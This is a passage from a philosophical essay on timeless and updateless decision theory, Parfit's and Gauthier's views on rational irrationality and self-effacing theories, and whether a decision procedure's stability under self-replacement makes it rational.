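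Working out what depends on a decision is difficult. Yudkowsky's online summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives a one-sentence version of the theory in which an agent chooses as though controlling the output of an abstract computation. To apply this, the agent has to know where else the computation occurs. That is easy to judge for two calculators adding the same numbers, but harder for two accomplices deciding whether to betray each other. One might think about his partner's children and then his own prison sentence, while the other thinks about his own sentence and then what a friend would do. If only identical trains of thought count as the same computation, the accomplices are running different ones. If "deciding whether to betray a friend" is a specific enough description, they are running the same one, but so is every informer who ever hesitated before betraying a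 friend.

The accomplice's choice can depend on whose reasoning he counts as related to his own. Suppose each man wrongly concludes that the other's reasoning is unrelated to his. Both talk, and each gets 1. Neither would accept a change that made him stay silent, because he believes that silence would only make him worse off, so both pass the test even though they do badly.

### Ignoring what one has learned

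A timeless agent may also regret knowing too much. Suppose two selfish brothers farm on opposite banks of a river that is about to flood one farm and is equally likely to flood either. The brother whose farm stays dry can help the other, which lowers his own payoff by 2 and raises his brother's by 8. They will never need each other again, and they reason alike. Before the flood, a policy of helping is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2, or 3, to each brother, so each would take a pill that made him help.

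After the flood, the brother whose farm stayed dry gains nothing by helping, although his brother would have helped him if the dry farm had flooded instead. The traveller in the desert case can reason that he would not be in town if he were someone who wouldn't pay, but the dry farm would be dry whatever its owner decided. If the brother on the dry farm takes what he has seen as given, he keeps his 2 units, even though before the flood he would have paid to become someone who gave them up.

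The programmer Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* considers a decision algorithm that knows its own code, takes all its memories and observations as input, and must choose an output. In the updateless approach that grew out of this work, the agent picks a policy that gives a response to every possible input, and judges that policy as though it had not yet learned which input it would receive. The brother on dry land then helps, because the policy that looked best before the flood includes helping.

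It is hard to say how much he should ignore. If he ignores which farm flooded, he might also ignore that he owns a farm. He could have been a beggar, and if farmers reason alike, a policy of giving to beggars would then have served him well. This reasoning, taken far enough, could make a selfish man charitable to anyone he might have been. To limit it, he needs a starting point and a set of beliefs to hold there before he has any evidence. Once he has fixed these, he passes the test almost automatically, because his rule is to follow whichever policy looked best from that point.

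Brothers who care about each other don't need any of this. A man who gives his brother's losses more than a quarter as much weight as his own will help after the flood, even though he knows his own farm is dry. Before the flood, he also has no wish to change how he would behave.

### Making oneself irrational

Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit gives a counterexample based on an idea of Thomas Schelling's. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens the safe holding his gold. The robber will probably kill them all even if he gets the gold, because they could identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

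Gauthier replied that the man's crazy acts were useful, since they convinced the robber that threats were pointless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. If the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, this achieves nothing. The act would still be rational on Gauthier's view, because it results from a disposition worth having.

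In Parfit's other main example, two people share an island and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has acquired a disposition always to carry out his threats. The other avoids slavery by acquiring a disposition always to ignore them. The bomber forgets that the other man ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit replies that ignoring threats might have saved the man's life in the past, in which case the revised view still implies that it is rational for him to die rather than give up a coconut.

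Gauthier could instead require that the disposition benefit the man now. The man could then hand over the coconut. But the traveller could also keep his $1,000, because his honesty stopped benefiting him when he got out of the car. Gauthier needs a principle that applies to the traveller but not to the man on the island, and he can't get one by looking only at whether the disposition is advantageous.

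A functional decision theorist may have a better answer. The driver's decision depended on whether the traveller would pay, but the bomber forgot what kind of man he was threatening. If the man can tell that the bomber has forgotten, he can give up the coconut without becoming someone a more attentive bomber could enslave. This answer relies on functional decision theory's account of what depends on a decision. Parfit would not have accepted that account as a reason to pay once in town.

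Parfit makes a similar point about beliefs. Suppose self-interest would lead the traveller to make himself believe that keeping promises is rational even when it is worse for him. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with the objection that this can't support the belief. If the self-interest theory is true, the belief is false, because it contradicts the theory. If the theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe according to it.

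Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it requires everyone who accepts it to try to believe something else. Such a theory fails the self-replacement test completely, but he denies that this makes it false. He imagines that Satan knows which theory of rationality is best and makes believing it have bad effects by its own standard. That theory would still be the best one, even though people would have good reason to want to believe another.

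### Clare's child

Parfit applied the same reasoning to parental love. In his example, Clare, a consequentialist, can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child because she loves him. She believes that helping the stranger would have had better results, and that she has therefore acted wrongly.

She also thinks it would be wrong to give up the love that made her do it. Much of people's happiness comes from loving particular people, so a world of parents who cared equally about everyone would probably be worse. Parfit calls her choice "blameless wrongdoing" because it comes from a motive she ought to keep.

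Parfit then considers a case in which Clare could save either her child's life or the lives of several strangers, and saves her child. The loss of life might be great enough that it would have been better if she had never loved him. But she had no reason to expect this when she came to love him, and she couldn't have stopped loving him in time to save the strangers. Parfit grants that a love that stopped whenever more lives were at stake might have better results, but he thinks people are incapable of it.

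Clare's love for her child passes the test. She would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to him, both as a mother who wants him to do well and as a consequentialist who thinks the world is better with such love in it. Yet by her theory, some of what the love leads her to do is wrong. Someone who rejects the theory may think that she did nothing wrong, but her case still shows that a person can consistently endorse a motive and criticise an act that comes from it.

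### Stable or rational?

Some absurd procedures pass the test. Yudkowsky observes that an agent who always picks the first option in alphabetical order would keep that rule when choosing among decision theories, since none of their names comes before "alphabetical". The causal reasoner's successor also passes, although the original reasoner failed. It counts predictions made after a cutoff date as depending on what it decides and earlier ones as settled, and by that standard it would gain nothing by moving the date. It still treats Anna and Beth differently for no reason that either woman would recognise.

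Failing the test doesn't prove an agent irrational either, even in the desert. Yudkowsky quotes a defence of causal theory from the philosopher James Joyce, whose character Rachel takes $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem. She admits she would have been better off as the kind of person who refuses it. But she says that when she wishes to be that kind of person, she is wishing for the options such people get, not approving of their choice. A traveller in town could likewise be glad he took a pill and still think the pill is making him pay for nothing.

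Schwarz describes students who argued for taking only the closed box on the ground that committing to do so makes the million likely to be there. He agrees that someone who can commit in advance should do so. But such a commitment turns one's future self into an automaton who no longer decides anything, so its usefulness doesn't settle what someone who is still free to decide should do. Many of the students came to agree that their argument also favours taking one box when both are transparent. The traveller in town likewise already knows the outcome, since he can see that he is alive. A defender of timeless decision theory would accept the result and pay. Anyone who finds it absurd to leave money in a transparent box has reason to doubt that wanting to commit oneself can justify the later choice.

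One can also ask why an agent should want a stable procedure at all. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that some core requirements of standard decision theory, such as having preferences that don't run in circles, apply only to people who want stable dispositions to choose. Other people can take suitable means to their ends while choosing more freely than the standard theory allows. Thoma was not discussing self-replacement, but a similar argument applies. A traveller who wants to be willing to pay in the desert but unwilling in town need not be mistaken about how to get what he wants, although a driver who can read faces will keep him from being both.

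Other people therefore have a practical interest in whether someone's loyalty is stable, even if stability doesn't make that loyalty rational. Suppose Gil and Frank are both stranded in the desert, and a pharmacy at the edge of town sells the guilt pill. Both sincerely dislike the thought of cheating their rescuer. A driver who knows about the pharmacy and the difference between the two men should give the ride to Frank.
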